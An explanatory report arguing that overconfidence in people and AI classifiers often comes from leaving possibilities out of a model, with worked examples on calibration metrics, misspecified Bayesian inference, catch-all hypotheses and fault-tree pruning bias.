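# Unmodelled possibilities as an explanation of overconfidence in AI systems and human forecasters

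## What are overconfidence and unmodelled possibilities?

Someone is overconfident when they are right less often than they expect to be. For example, a forecaster who is 90% sure of each of a hundred claims but right about only seventy is overconfident. Psychologists have measured overconfidence in people since at least the 1970s. Computer scientists look for it in image classifiers, which assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels, and in language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

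One explanation of overconfidence, which this report calls the omission account, is that people and AI systems routinely divide their probability among the possibilities they have represented and keep too little for the rest. Because probabilities have to add up to 100%, this tends to make them too sure of the possibility they think most likely. For example, a traveller who expects a flight to be on time, late or cancelled splits the 100% among those three and leaves nothing for a landing in another city.

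### Calibration and two ways to score it

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, a predictor with answer $\hat{Y}$ and confidence $\hat{P}$ is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p,$$

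where $Y$ is the true answer. Calibration is a property of a run of predictions. One forecast of 90% followed by a dry day shows very little.

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on ten days, with these results:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency | Stated minus observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | −20 points |
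| 75% (average) | 10 | 7 | 70% | +5 points |

The forecaster is overconfident at the 90% level, underconfident at the 60% level, and overconfident by 5 points on average. People use the word "overconfident" both for the average and for a single level, and in this case the two readings give very different impressions. (Ten days are also far too few to convict anybody. If the days are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do this badly or worse on five 90% forecasts about 8% of the time.)

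Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the table into one number. Guo and colleagues sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The forecaster always thinks rain more likely than not, so the predicted answer is always "rain" and the confidence is the stated chance. With the 90% and 60% forecasts in separate bins, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so a high ECE is not by itself evidence of overconfidence. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. One wide bin from 50% to 100% would let the two errors partly cancel, reducing the ECE to 0.05 on the same ten forecasts. *Measuring Calibration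 in Deep Learning* (2019) criticizes the original definition for leaving the binning ambiguous.

The Brier score is older and comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 for the class that occurred, 0 for the others), adding over the classes, and averaging over the occasions:

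$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(f_{ij} - E_{ij})^2.$$

Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On the ten days above, each rainy day at 90% adds 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the sum, and each dry day at 90% adds 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. At 60%, a rainy day adds 0.32 and a dry day 0.72. The total is 3 × 0.02 + 2 × 1.62 + 4 × 0.32 + 0.72 = 5.30, and the score is 0.53. More than half of it comes from the two confident misses. (For yes-or-no events most people now count only the probability of the event itself, which halves everything: 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

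A forecaster who had said 70% every day would have had a better Brier score, 0.42, and an ECE of zero. One who had said 100% on the seven wet days and 0% on the three dry ones would have scored zero on both. So the Brier score depends on how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones as well as on calibration. In Brier's own example, ten real forecasts for days of which three were rainy scored 0.19, against 0.42 for a constant forecast of 30%. A Brier score can therefore improve through sharper discrimination while overconfidence stays the same, which is why *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* argues for a metric that measures only calibration.

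For classifiers with more than two classes, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes full calibration from top-label calibration, which is weaker. Suppose a classifier outputs 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox for a picture. Full calibration requires that, among all pictures with exactly this output, 70% show cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes. Top-label calibration only requires that, among all pictures where the most probable class gets 70%, that class is correct 70% of the time, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided. ECE, as researchers usually compute it, checks only top-label calibration.

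### Three things people call overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" for three different errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three overestimates his score. A student who thinks she got the best score in the class when half the class beat her overplaces herself. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. If a hundred students are all at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and more than twenty of them scored above five, their judgements are overprecise. Those students are also too pessimistic about their scores, so people can be overprecise and too modest about their scores at the same time.

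The omission account is about the probabilities and intervals that people and systems state, so it applies to overprecision and not to overplacement. Overestimation is harder to set aside, because the most common experimental format mixes it with overprecision. In that format, a participant decides, for example, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then gives a probability, from 50% to 100%, that the answer is correct. A participant who is too sure overrates both their performance on that item and the precision of their knowledge, and the data cannot separate the two. Moore and Healy estimate that about 74% of the studies on overestimation used this format. Top-label confidence in a classifier has the same structure, so ECE has the same problem.

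One way to test for overconfidence is to ask people for ranges. For example, a person might give a range that should contain the length of the Nile with 90% probability. Over many such questions, about nine in ten ranges should contain the true figure. If far fewer do, the ranges are too narrow. In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues describe overprecision as concentrating too much probability around the favoured answer, relative to the judge's accuracy.

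### Closed and open worlds

An airline's timetable lists every flight it runs, so if a flight isn't listed, the airline doesn't run it. But owls may live in a wood even if a birdwatcher who spent one morning there has none on their list.

Reading the timetable that way relies on the closed-world assumption that anything one cannot find in the list or derive from it is false. Under the open-world assumption, which suits the bird list, it is merely unknown. Both terms come from *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), which gives the example of an Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Toulouse that has no entry in the database. The paper also describes a school with four teachers and a record of who teaches whom. If someone asks which teachers do *not* teach a certain student, the open-world answer is nobody, because a missing entry doesn't show that a teacher doesn't teach the student. The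 closed-world answer is the two teachers with no entry for that student, which is what anyone running the school would expect.

Reiter closes the world because negative facts vastly outnumber positive ones and nobody could store them all. He acknowledges that the method presumes total knowledge of the domain. He proves that under this assumption every minimal answer is definite, so no query returns "she is in one city or the other". But the method can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the database contains only the statement that $a$ or $b$ has some property. Nobody can derive the property for $a$ alone or for $b$ alone, so the closed-world rule makes it false for both, which contradicts the statement.

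Reiter was writing about logic. The counterpart for probabilities is to assign zero probability to anything not on the list, and many standard methods do this implicitly. Brier requires the classes to be mutually exclusive and exhaustive. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* defines calibration on the assumption that the true label is one of the classifier's $k$ labels, whose probabilities sum to one. This does no harm when forecasting rain, because "no rain" covers every other outcome. It is a problem for the cat, dog and fox classifier, because when shown a badger it still divides 100% of the probability among three wrong labels.

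The obvious fix is to add a catch-all category called "something else", which makes any list of possibilities exhaustive. Deciding how much probability to assign to it is much harder.

### Missing outcomes, missing causes and missing facts

A forecast can omit an outcome or a cause, and the effects differ. An omitted outcome is a result that the forecaster or system had no category for, such as the diversion to another city or the badger. Its stated probability is zero, and when it happens, every listed outcome turns out wrong. An omitted cause is a way for a listed outcome to happen that the forecaster or system did not consider. Our traveller gave "late" a probability of 10%, thinking of weather and crew shortages. They had not considered a failure of the airport's check-in computers, so 10% may be too low, even though no outcome is missing from the list.

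A catch-all therefore doesn't ensure that every cause has been considered. "On time" and "not on time" cover every outcome, but causes of either can still be missing. The same is true of the Nile question. Every possible length is already on the number line, but the judge may lack a reason to think their guess is far off. Omitted causes don't always produce overconfidence, either. If the traveller has also forgotten that airlines pad their schedules, they have left out a reason they might arrive on time, and may be *less* sure of it than they should be. Omission explains overconfidence only if the missing causes, on balance, count against the favoured answer.

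*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) defines unknown evidence as a variable whose value a person does not know, but which should change their confidence if they did. Its example is Saddam Hussein's motive for refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors before the Iraq war. He might have wanted the world to think he had weapons of mass destruction, so that he looked strong, or to think he had none, so that he could avoid an invasion. An observer who notices this question learns nothing new about the weapons, but has reason to be less sure about them. The motive is then a known unknown, because the observer has thought of the question but lacks the answer. An unknown unknown is a question the observer has not thought of. If they name it when asked, it becomes a known unknown.

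Missing evidence and omitted outcomes call for different corrections. Walters and colleagues predict that someone who appreciates how much evidence is missing will move towards the "ignorance prior", an equal share of $1/n$ for each of $n$ alternatives. The traveller with three outcomes would move towards giving each a third. This lowers confidence in the favourite but still leaves no probability for the diversion. Allowing for an omitted outcome requires giving the listed outcomes a total probability below 1.

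### A weak and a strong form of the account

In the weak form of the omission account, omission is one cause of overconfidence. *Known Unknowns* defends a similar view, that overconfidence is "often driven by the neglect of unknowns" and that this neglect may matter as much as biased handling of the evidence people have. Walters and colleagues connect this neglect to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's principle "What You See is All There Is", according to which people judge from the information in front of them and fail to allow for what is missing. Neglecting unknowns is broader than omission, because someone can have a question in mind and still give it no weight.

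The strong form holds that omission is the main cause, in people and machines alike. Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, comes close to it. He attributes overprecision to neglect of all the ways in which one could be wrong, which are often too many to consider, and he means the explanation to cover artificially intelligent agents as well as people. (He has since planned a direct comparison: Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, proposes to elicit belief distributions from both and to count a distribution as overprecise when it is narrower than the true one.)

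Little, Moore and colleagues (2025) make this idea more precise with a formal model in *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision*. The people in the model make simplifying assumptions and account properly for the uncertainty that remains, but they underrate the uncertainty they assumed away. They can therefore reason correctly within their assumptions and still be too sure of their conclusions.

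The main rival explanations of overconfidence are random error in judgement, a search for evidence that favours the answer already preferred, and, in AI systems, training that raises confidence regardless of which possibilities the system has represented. The weak form of the unmodelled-possibilities explanation is compatible with all three, but the strong form holds only if they account for little of the overconfidence.

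The explanation also has to avoid becoming true by definition. Anyone who is overconfident has given too little probability to being wrong, so if "a way of being wrong" can be anything at all, every case of overconfidence counts as neglecting one. In the absinthe question, the participant sees both possible answers, so whatever they left out must be a cause, perhaps some reason why their memory of the word might mislead them. The account explains overconfidence only if one can identify the omission without first checking whether the confidence was too high. This is fairly easy with an image classifier, at least for outcomes, because anyone can read the list of labels. An experimenter can't directly observe which possibilities a person has considered, so they have to add or remove some and see whether the person's confidence changes.

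## Why does an incomplete model give overconfident probabilities?

Suppose a wildlife camera sends its pictures to the classifier that has labels only for cats, dogs and foxes. Among pictures with a certain blurry grey shape, 60% show cats, 10% dogs, 5% foxes and 25% badgers. A classifier that gets the proportions among its three labels exactly right, and whose probabilities add up to 100%, gives these outputs:

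| Animal | True frequency | Reported probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 60% | 80.0% |
| Dog | 10% | 13.3% |
| Fox | 5% | 6.7% |
| Badger | 25% | 0% |

Cats, dogs and foxes make up 75% of the pictures, so the classifier in effect divides each true frequency by 0.75. In general, if the omitted outcomes have a total probability of $u$, a listed outcome with a true probability of $p$ gets a reported probability of

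$$\hat{p} = \frac{p}{1-u}.$$

Every listed outcome grows by the same factor, so the favourite gains the most percentage points. The effect is small when surprises are rare: if badgers made up only 1% of the pictures, a true 60% would become 60.6%. (Most image classifiers get their probabilities from a function called softmax, which makes them sum to one whatever the picture shows.)

The 80% is the correct probability of a cat *if* the animal is a cat, a dog or a fox, but it is a mistake to read it as the probability of a cat without that condition. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) makes the same point about scientific measurements, whose stated uncertainties depend heavily on whether the model behind them is correct.

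The formula assumes that the classifier gets the proportions among the listed outcomes right. If it underrated cats relative to dogs and foxes, it might report the correct 60% by luck. Leaving out outcomes also makes the classifier slightly underconfident when it rules out a listed one. It gives "not a fox" 93.3%, when the true figure is 95%.

The same arithmetic can apply when a model omits a cause. Suppose our traveller considers weather and crew shortages and concludes that the flight has a 90% chance of being on time. But on one day in ten, independently of those problems, the check-in computers fail and delay every flight. The true chance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and 0.81/(1 − 0.10) gives the traveller's 90%. The arithmetic is the same only because the overlooked cause always prevents the predicted outcome.

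### More data can make it worse

Evidence doesn't necessarily correct an incomplete list of hypotheses. The standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence is Bayes's rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true. It then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities. Because of this rescaling, the posteriors sum to one even if every hypothesis on the list fits the data very poorly.

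Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a coin. The coin is fair, but an observer considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and starts with a probability of one half on each. Each head multiplies the odds on the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, each toss moves the odds up or down by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so after $x$ heads in $n$ tosses,

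$$\ln \frac{P(\text{60\% heads} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{40\% heads} \mid \text{data})} = 0.405\,(2x - n).$$

Because the coin is fair, steps up and down are equally likely, and the log-odds follow a random walk. After $n$ tosses, they are typically about $\sqrt{n}$ steps from their starting point, or about 32 steps after 1,000 tosses. To be 99.9% sure of one hypothesis, the observer needs log-odds of 6.9, or just over 17 steps.

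A lead of 18 heads or 18 tails is enough to make an observer more than 99.9% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. For example, an observer who sees 509 heads and 491 tails becomes more than 99.9% sure that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. About 59% of runs of 1,000 tosses end with this much confidence in a false hypothesis. Extreme confidence is even more common after longer runs. Yang and Zhu calculate that the posterior ends up between 1% and 99% in 27.2% of runs of 1,000 tosses, 8.8% of runs of 10,000 and 0.9% of runs of a million.

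The data also make the observer's forecasts of the next toss worse. Before the first toss, the two hypotheses average out to a 50% chance of heads, which is correct. After 509 heads in 1,000 tosses, the observer puts the chance at almost exactly 60%.

The data are strong evidence against both hypotheses. With 509 heads, the likelihood of a fair coin is about 19 million times that of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the observer had given the fair coin a prior of just one in a thousand, they would have favoured it by about 38,000 to 1 after seeing the data. But leaving it out gives it a prior of zero, which Bayes's rule can never raise.

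This is the idea behind what game theorists call a "grain of truth". De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, gives the definition: a person's overall probability function $P$ holds a grain of the true hypothesis $H^*$ if

$$P = a H^* + (1-a)P' \quad \text{for some } a > 0,$$

where $P'$ is any other probability function. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then guarantees, with probability one, that the person's forecasts of future events converge on the true probabilities. The size of $a$ affects how long this takes but not whether it happens. The coin observer has no such guarantee.

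### Converging on the closest wrong hypothesis

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses is the process that generated the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior of such a model concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses as data accumulate. This set may contain several hypotheses, and the posterior may keep shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much more flexible models, where the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is how much higher the log-likelihood of the truth is than that of the hypothesis, on average per observation.

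The 40% and 60% hypotheses have the same divergence from the fair coin, 0.020 per toss. An observer who kept tossing forever would switch infinitely often between being nearly certain of one and nearly certain of the other.

If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, its probability eventually approaches 100%, but Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable." They replace the 40% hypothesis with 42%, which lowers its divergence to 0.013. The log-odds now drift towards 42% by about 0.007 per toss, while each toss still moves them up or down by about 0.36. The total drift doesn't exceed the typical random movement until about 2,400 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, 14.8% of runs put more than 99% on the 60% hypothesis, even though it is further from the truth.

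Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer evolutionary trees from genetic sequences, and the posterior probabilities are often suspiciously high. The first such calculation, on five species of great apes and 739 sites in their DNA, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999. Biologists sometimes change the assumed model of evolution and get a conflicting tree from the same data, also with an extremely high probability, so at least one of the trees must be wrong.

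Yang and Zhu tested their explanation on simulated sequences in which some sites evolved faster than others, using a model that assumes all sites evolve at the same rate. With 10,000 sites and a nominal error rate of 1%, the analysis rejected the true tree in 25.0% of data sets and accepted a wrong one in 16.6%. This is closer to the example of the traveller's computer failure than to that of the badger, because the analysis included the true tree among the candidates but left out the variation in rates.

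Bayesian methods give much more accurate probabilities when the model is complete. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* describes earlier simulations in which the priors exactly matched the conditions that generated the data, and the average posterior probability accurately predicted the share of inferred trees that were correct. Overconfidence also occurs outside biology. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents prominent cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience where one model received almost all the probability, although other measures of fit showed no large differences between the candidates.

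A misspecified model can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on what is wrong with it. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, a scientist asks whether a balance reads too high or too low, when it is actually fair. The posterior probabilities pile up near 0 and 1 if the scientist assumes the measurements are more precise than they are, but cluster around one half if the scientist assumes they are less precise.

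Some Bayesians would call the coin result user error, since the observer should have included the fair coin. Yang and Zhu acknowledge this defence but reply that a method of inference should not be extremely sensitive to the assumed model. *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* likewise treats the result as an unattractive feature of the Bayesian approach to science. Both sides agree that the problem starts with an incomplete list of possibilities, so the omission account depends little on who is right.

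The observer could at least have noticed that something was wrong. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, 509 heads in 1,000 tosses is almost six standard deviations below the expected 600. Yang and Zhu recommend checks like this, which compare the data with the model's predictions. The observer can learn from such a check that the list is inadequate, but not what to add to it or how much probability to move.

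### Why "something else" is hard to update

Evidence can't easily raise or lower the probability of a catch-all hypothesis, because Bayes's rule needs a likelihood for every hypothesis and a catch-all doesn't have one. For example, "the chance of heads is neither 40% nor 60%" covers a fair coin, a coin that almost never lands heads, and a coin whose tosses depend on one another. The probability of 509 heads is very different for each of these coins. Averaging over them would require weights for hypotheses that nobody has formulated yet.

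The catch-all's prior is also a problem. According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), the philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, suggested giving it no numerical prior.

Wenmackers and Romeijn show with an example how much depends on the missing likelihood. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. The likelihoods are 0.01⁵ for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ for a careless one, so if she started at even odds, she now favours "careless" by 3.2 million to 1.

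Suppose she had kept back 1% for "something else" and split the other 99% evenly. If five positives have zero probability under the catch-all, the kitchen is still almost certainly careless. If they have a probability of one, her probability for the original "careless" hypothesis drops to 1.6%. The label "something else" gives her no reason to choose zero, one or anything in between.

The inspector then realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would come back positive. Unlike the catch-all, this hypothesis has a likelihood, which is 1. She can now do the calculation, but only because she has thought of the possibility that the catch-all represented.

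### Adding possibilities as people think of them

Standard Bayesianism has no step for adding a hypothesis halfway through. Wenmackers and Romeijn propose one in their framework, open-minded Bayesianism. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, it takes its prior from the catch-all, and the ratios among the old hypotheses' probabilities stay the same. If the inspector assigns the catch-all's whole 1% to the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated, the five old results raise its probability to 98.4%.

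The ratio between the two original hypotheses is still 3.2 million to 1, but both assumed that the strips worked. If contamination is equally likely whichever kind of kitchen she visits, including it lowers her overall odds that this one is careless to about even.

In the proposal's "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior, $\tau$, and a likelihood, but both are symbols without values. The "silent" version leaves them out and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the current list. A hybrid follows the silent version until a new hypothesis is added, then takes that hypothesis's prior from $\tau$.

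None of this lowers anyone's confidence before someone proposes the new hypothesis. The silent version gives the same kind of number as the camera's 80%, but labels it as conditional. The vocal version multiplies that number by $1-\tau$, which is the right correction in principle, but no one can use it until $\tau$ has a value. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, add that if $\tau$ has no definite value, it is unclear whether $\tau$ limits how much probability new hypotheses can take from it.

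Wenmackers and Romeijn mainly ask whether an open-minded Bayesian who has found the true hypothesis will come to predict correctly. This will happen if new hypotheses eventually stop appearing, because the list is then fixed and includes the true one. If new hypotheses keep appearing forever, none of their versions of open-minded Bayesianism guarantees that it will happen.

The silent version fails because it sets no limit on the probability an observer can give a new hypothesis. Suppose a coin is fair, and the observer's list already includes that hypothesis. Someone repeatedly proposes a new theory that the next toss will certainly be heads, and the observer gives each such theory 60%. Each time, the observer's forecast for heads will be at least 60%, however much data they have seen.

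The hybrid sets a limit, but hypotheses tailored to past data can get around it. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the fair-coin hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of about one in a million. A hypothesis written afterwards to fit that sequence can give it a probability of 1. Even with a prior of one in ten thousand, the new hypothesis is then favoured over the fair coin by about 105 to 1. It will soon fail, but another can replace it, and de Heide constructs an endless series of such hypotheses that keeps the forecasts away from the truth. She thinks the greater danger is that later theories keep getting too much probability, whereas the philosopher John Earman had worried that a shrinking catch-all would leave them too little to compete.

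Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to let only new evidence support a new hypothesis. The hypothesis gets a limited prior, and the person then treats it as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as their own earlier forecasts did. This restores a version of the guarantee, but it has a serious drawback for the inspector. Contaminated strips would start with a probability of 1%, and the five positives wouldn't raise it, even though contamination explains them far better than a careless kitchen does. She would have to order more dishes, and it would take three more positives for contamination to overtake carelessness. Wenmackers and Romeijn, by contrast, designed their framework so that old evidence could support a new theory.

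The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose a closely related rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for people who become aware of new outcomes or actions. They derive it from conditions on how such people choose between actions. Under the rule, some probability moves to the new possibilities, and the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same factor. In the camera example, adding badgers at 25% multiplies 80%, 13.3% and 6.7% by 0.75, which restores the original 60%, 10% and 5%. The rule therefore corrects the original error if the old ratios were right and someone supplies the 25%.

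Keeping the ratios isn't always reasonable, though. If badgers drive foxes away, learning that there are badgers nearby should lower the probability of a fox by more than that of a cat. Similarly, the inspector can keep the ratio of 3.2 million to 1 between a careless and a careful kitchen only on the assumption that the strips work. If she kept it without that assumption, she would stay almost certain for no good reason.

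### Learning from the rate of surprise

The camera's owner can fix its confidence without ever finding out about badgers. Suppose they check 100 of the blurry pictures by hand and find that 25 show none of the three listed animals. They can then multiply all the classifier's probabilities for such pictures by 0.75. Its 80% for a cat becomes 60%, which is correct. The owner needs only an estimate of $u$, the rate of surprise, and 100 pictures give one with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. (The corrected system still can't tell which pictures show badgers. It is calibrated but no better at identifying animals.)

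Physicists have used a more elaborate version of this idea. Hatfield describes a method that William Press published in 1996, when estimates of the Hubble constant, the universe's expansion rate, disagreed badly. The method assumes that any measurement could be wrong, without specifying why, and estimates the share of good measurements from how well the measurements agree.

In Hatfield's toy example, two measurements of the same quantity give −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Conventional Bayesian updating combines them into an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35, which is more precise than either measurement even though they contradict each other. Press's method gives a much wider distribution because it allows for either or both measurements being wrong. Hatfield applied this method and a newer one to three scientific problems. Both methods typically doubled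 the central uncertainty and raised the probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. He adds that Press's estimate of the Hubble constant turned out to be accurate many years later.

Leaving possibilities out of a model need not cause lasting miscalibration. If surprises happen at a stable rate and the forecaster learns how each forecast turned out, they can lower their confidence by the right amount without identifying any of the missing possibilities. So when people or systems stay overconfident despite regular feedback, omission alone is not a full explanation. We also need to know why they haven't made this correction.

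In some fields, researchers never find out whether their answers were right. Biologists can't go back and watch species diverge, so they can't count how often the evolutionary trees they give a 99.9% probability are wrong. Press's method compares measurements with each other, so it doesn't need the right answer, but it can't detect an error that all the measurements share.

Rare surprises are also hard to learn from. If $u$ is 1%, a forecaster has a 37% chance of seeing no surprises in 100 forecasts. The correction they are missing is tiny for everyday purposes, but it may matter a great deal when deciding whether to launch a crewed spacecraft, one of the uses Hatfield has in mind.

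The rate can also change. Suppose badgers make up 10% of the blurry pictures in half the months of the year and 40% in the other half. The average is still 25%, so the owner's correction turns 80% into 60%, which is right over the whole year. But cats make up 72% of the pictures in the months with few badgers and 48% in the months with many. If badgers then become common all year round, the system is overconfident by 12 points again, and the owner won't know until they check another batch of pictures.

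## Do people neglect what is not on the list?

If people behave like the wildlife camera's classifier, removing items from a list should raise their estimates for everything left on it. Psychologists have tested this with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as an accident at a nuclear plant, and a missing branch can make the plant look safer than it is. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry reactor in Alabama. Its designers meant its five emergency cooling systems to be independent, but the cables that controlled them ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five.

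### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start. They showed one group of students a tree with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two more groups saw pruned trees, each missing three of the named branches. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch, making the numbers add up to 100. The students were told that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

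Someone who sees no ignition branch should count ignition failures under "all other problems". The students with the full tree attributed 7.8% of delays to "all other problems" and another 39.0% to starting, ignition and mischief. So the group whose tree lacked those three branches should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but it put only 14.0% there.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Pruned tree (29 students) | Pruned tree, with full allowance for the missing branches | Pruned tree, with no allowance for them |
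| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The last column is the full-tree figures divided by 0.61, the total share of the branches that stayed on the tree. The same rescaling turned the camera's 60% into 80%, and it predicts the students' answers almost exactly. Although the students had a category for the missing causes and a warning that some were missing, they answered nearly as if those causes didn't exist.

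The other pruned tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches. The 26 students who saw it should have put 61.1% under "all other problems" but put 22.7%. They would have put 16.7% if they had completely forgotten the missing branches, so they made a small allowance for them.

In a second study, the researchers found the same pattern and also asked how likely a starting failure was. People who saw a pruned tree thought it less likely than people who saw the full one, as one would expect when a list omits causes.

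Professional mechanics did better than students. The researchers gave the full tree to 13 mechanics and the first pruned tree to 16. The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. "All other problems" should have risen from 6.0% to 44.1%, but rose only to 21.5%. That is about 41% of the necessary increase, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, although the groups are too small for a precise comparison. In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo replicated the effect, now known as pruning bias, with professional managers.

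"Should" here means in line with the answers of other people who saw the full tree. The experiments show that people's estimates depend on which causes the diagram lists. Nobody checked either set of answers against garage records, so the experiments don't establish that the full-tree answers are the accurate ones.

### Why "all other problems" gets so little

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tests three explanations of pruning bias: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability is how easily examples come to mind, and "all other problems" may bring fewer to mind than "ignition system" does. Ambiguity means that people may be unsure where one branch ends and another begins. A student with no ignition branch might file an ignition fault under "battery", since both are electrical. Credibility is trust in the diagram, which may lead a student to assume that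 whoever drew it included all the common causes.

Only the availability explanation implies that people neglect the causes missing from the diagram. A student who files ignition faults under "battery" has still counted them, and one who trusts the diagram to be complete is making a sensible inference about the people who drew it.

The original instructions make the credibility explanation plausible. They warned that the list was incomplete but called its branches "major", so a student who knew little about cars could reasonably conclude that everything else was minor. A mechanic is less likely to have drawn that conclusion. Mechanics who saw the full tree attributed 24.8% of delays to the ignition system, and those who saw the pruned tree presumably knew just as well that ignition systems fail. To distinguish between the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story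 and separately observed people generating causes of the fault.

Availability might affect people's judgments through the causes they recall or through how easy recalling them feels. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) compared the two and found that people who generated fewer reasons for a failure gave more to "all other problems" than people who generated many. Generating many reasons was harder, and people apparently took this difficulty as a sign that such failures were rare. In two further experiments, ease of recall swayed people who knew little about the subject, while more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they had recalled. Knowledge also reduced pruning bias without removing it, which fits the mechanics' results.

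Trying to correct the bias by asking novices for a long list of overlooked causes might therefore leave them more convinced that they have overlooked very little.

### Packing and unpacking

Fault trees are one case of a more general effect, in which the probability people give an event depends on how someone describes it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If $s(A)$ and $s(B)$ are the supports of two competing descriptions, the judged probability of $A$ is

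$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

Suppose a driver's support for "all other problems" is 10, and their support for the named branches together is 30. They give "all other problems" a probability of 10/40, or 0.25. Someone then unpacks "all other problems" into starting, ignition and mischief, which have supports of 6, 5 and 7. These add up to 18, so the probability rises to 18/48, or 0.375. The probability of the named branches falls from 0.75 to 0.625, although the driver has learned nothing new.

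The same arithmetic shows how much support the students' estimates lost when branches were packed into "all other problems". If each branch's percentage on the full tree is taken as its support, and the ratio rule also holds for more than two branches, battery, fuel and engine have a combined support of 53.3. For "all other problems" to get 14.0% against them, its support must be about 8.7. Its support on the full tree was 7.8, so packing in the three branches that the researchers removed added only about 0.9, although those branches had a combined support of 39.0.

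Support theory predicts overconfidence whenever people compare a detailed favourite with a vague alternative such as "something else", because the alternative gets too little support. Describing the favourite in more detail makes this worse, so detail can raise confidence as easily as lower it. For example, a traveller who imagines several specific ways of arriving on time will become surer of doing so.

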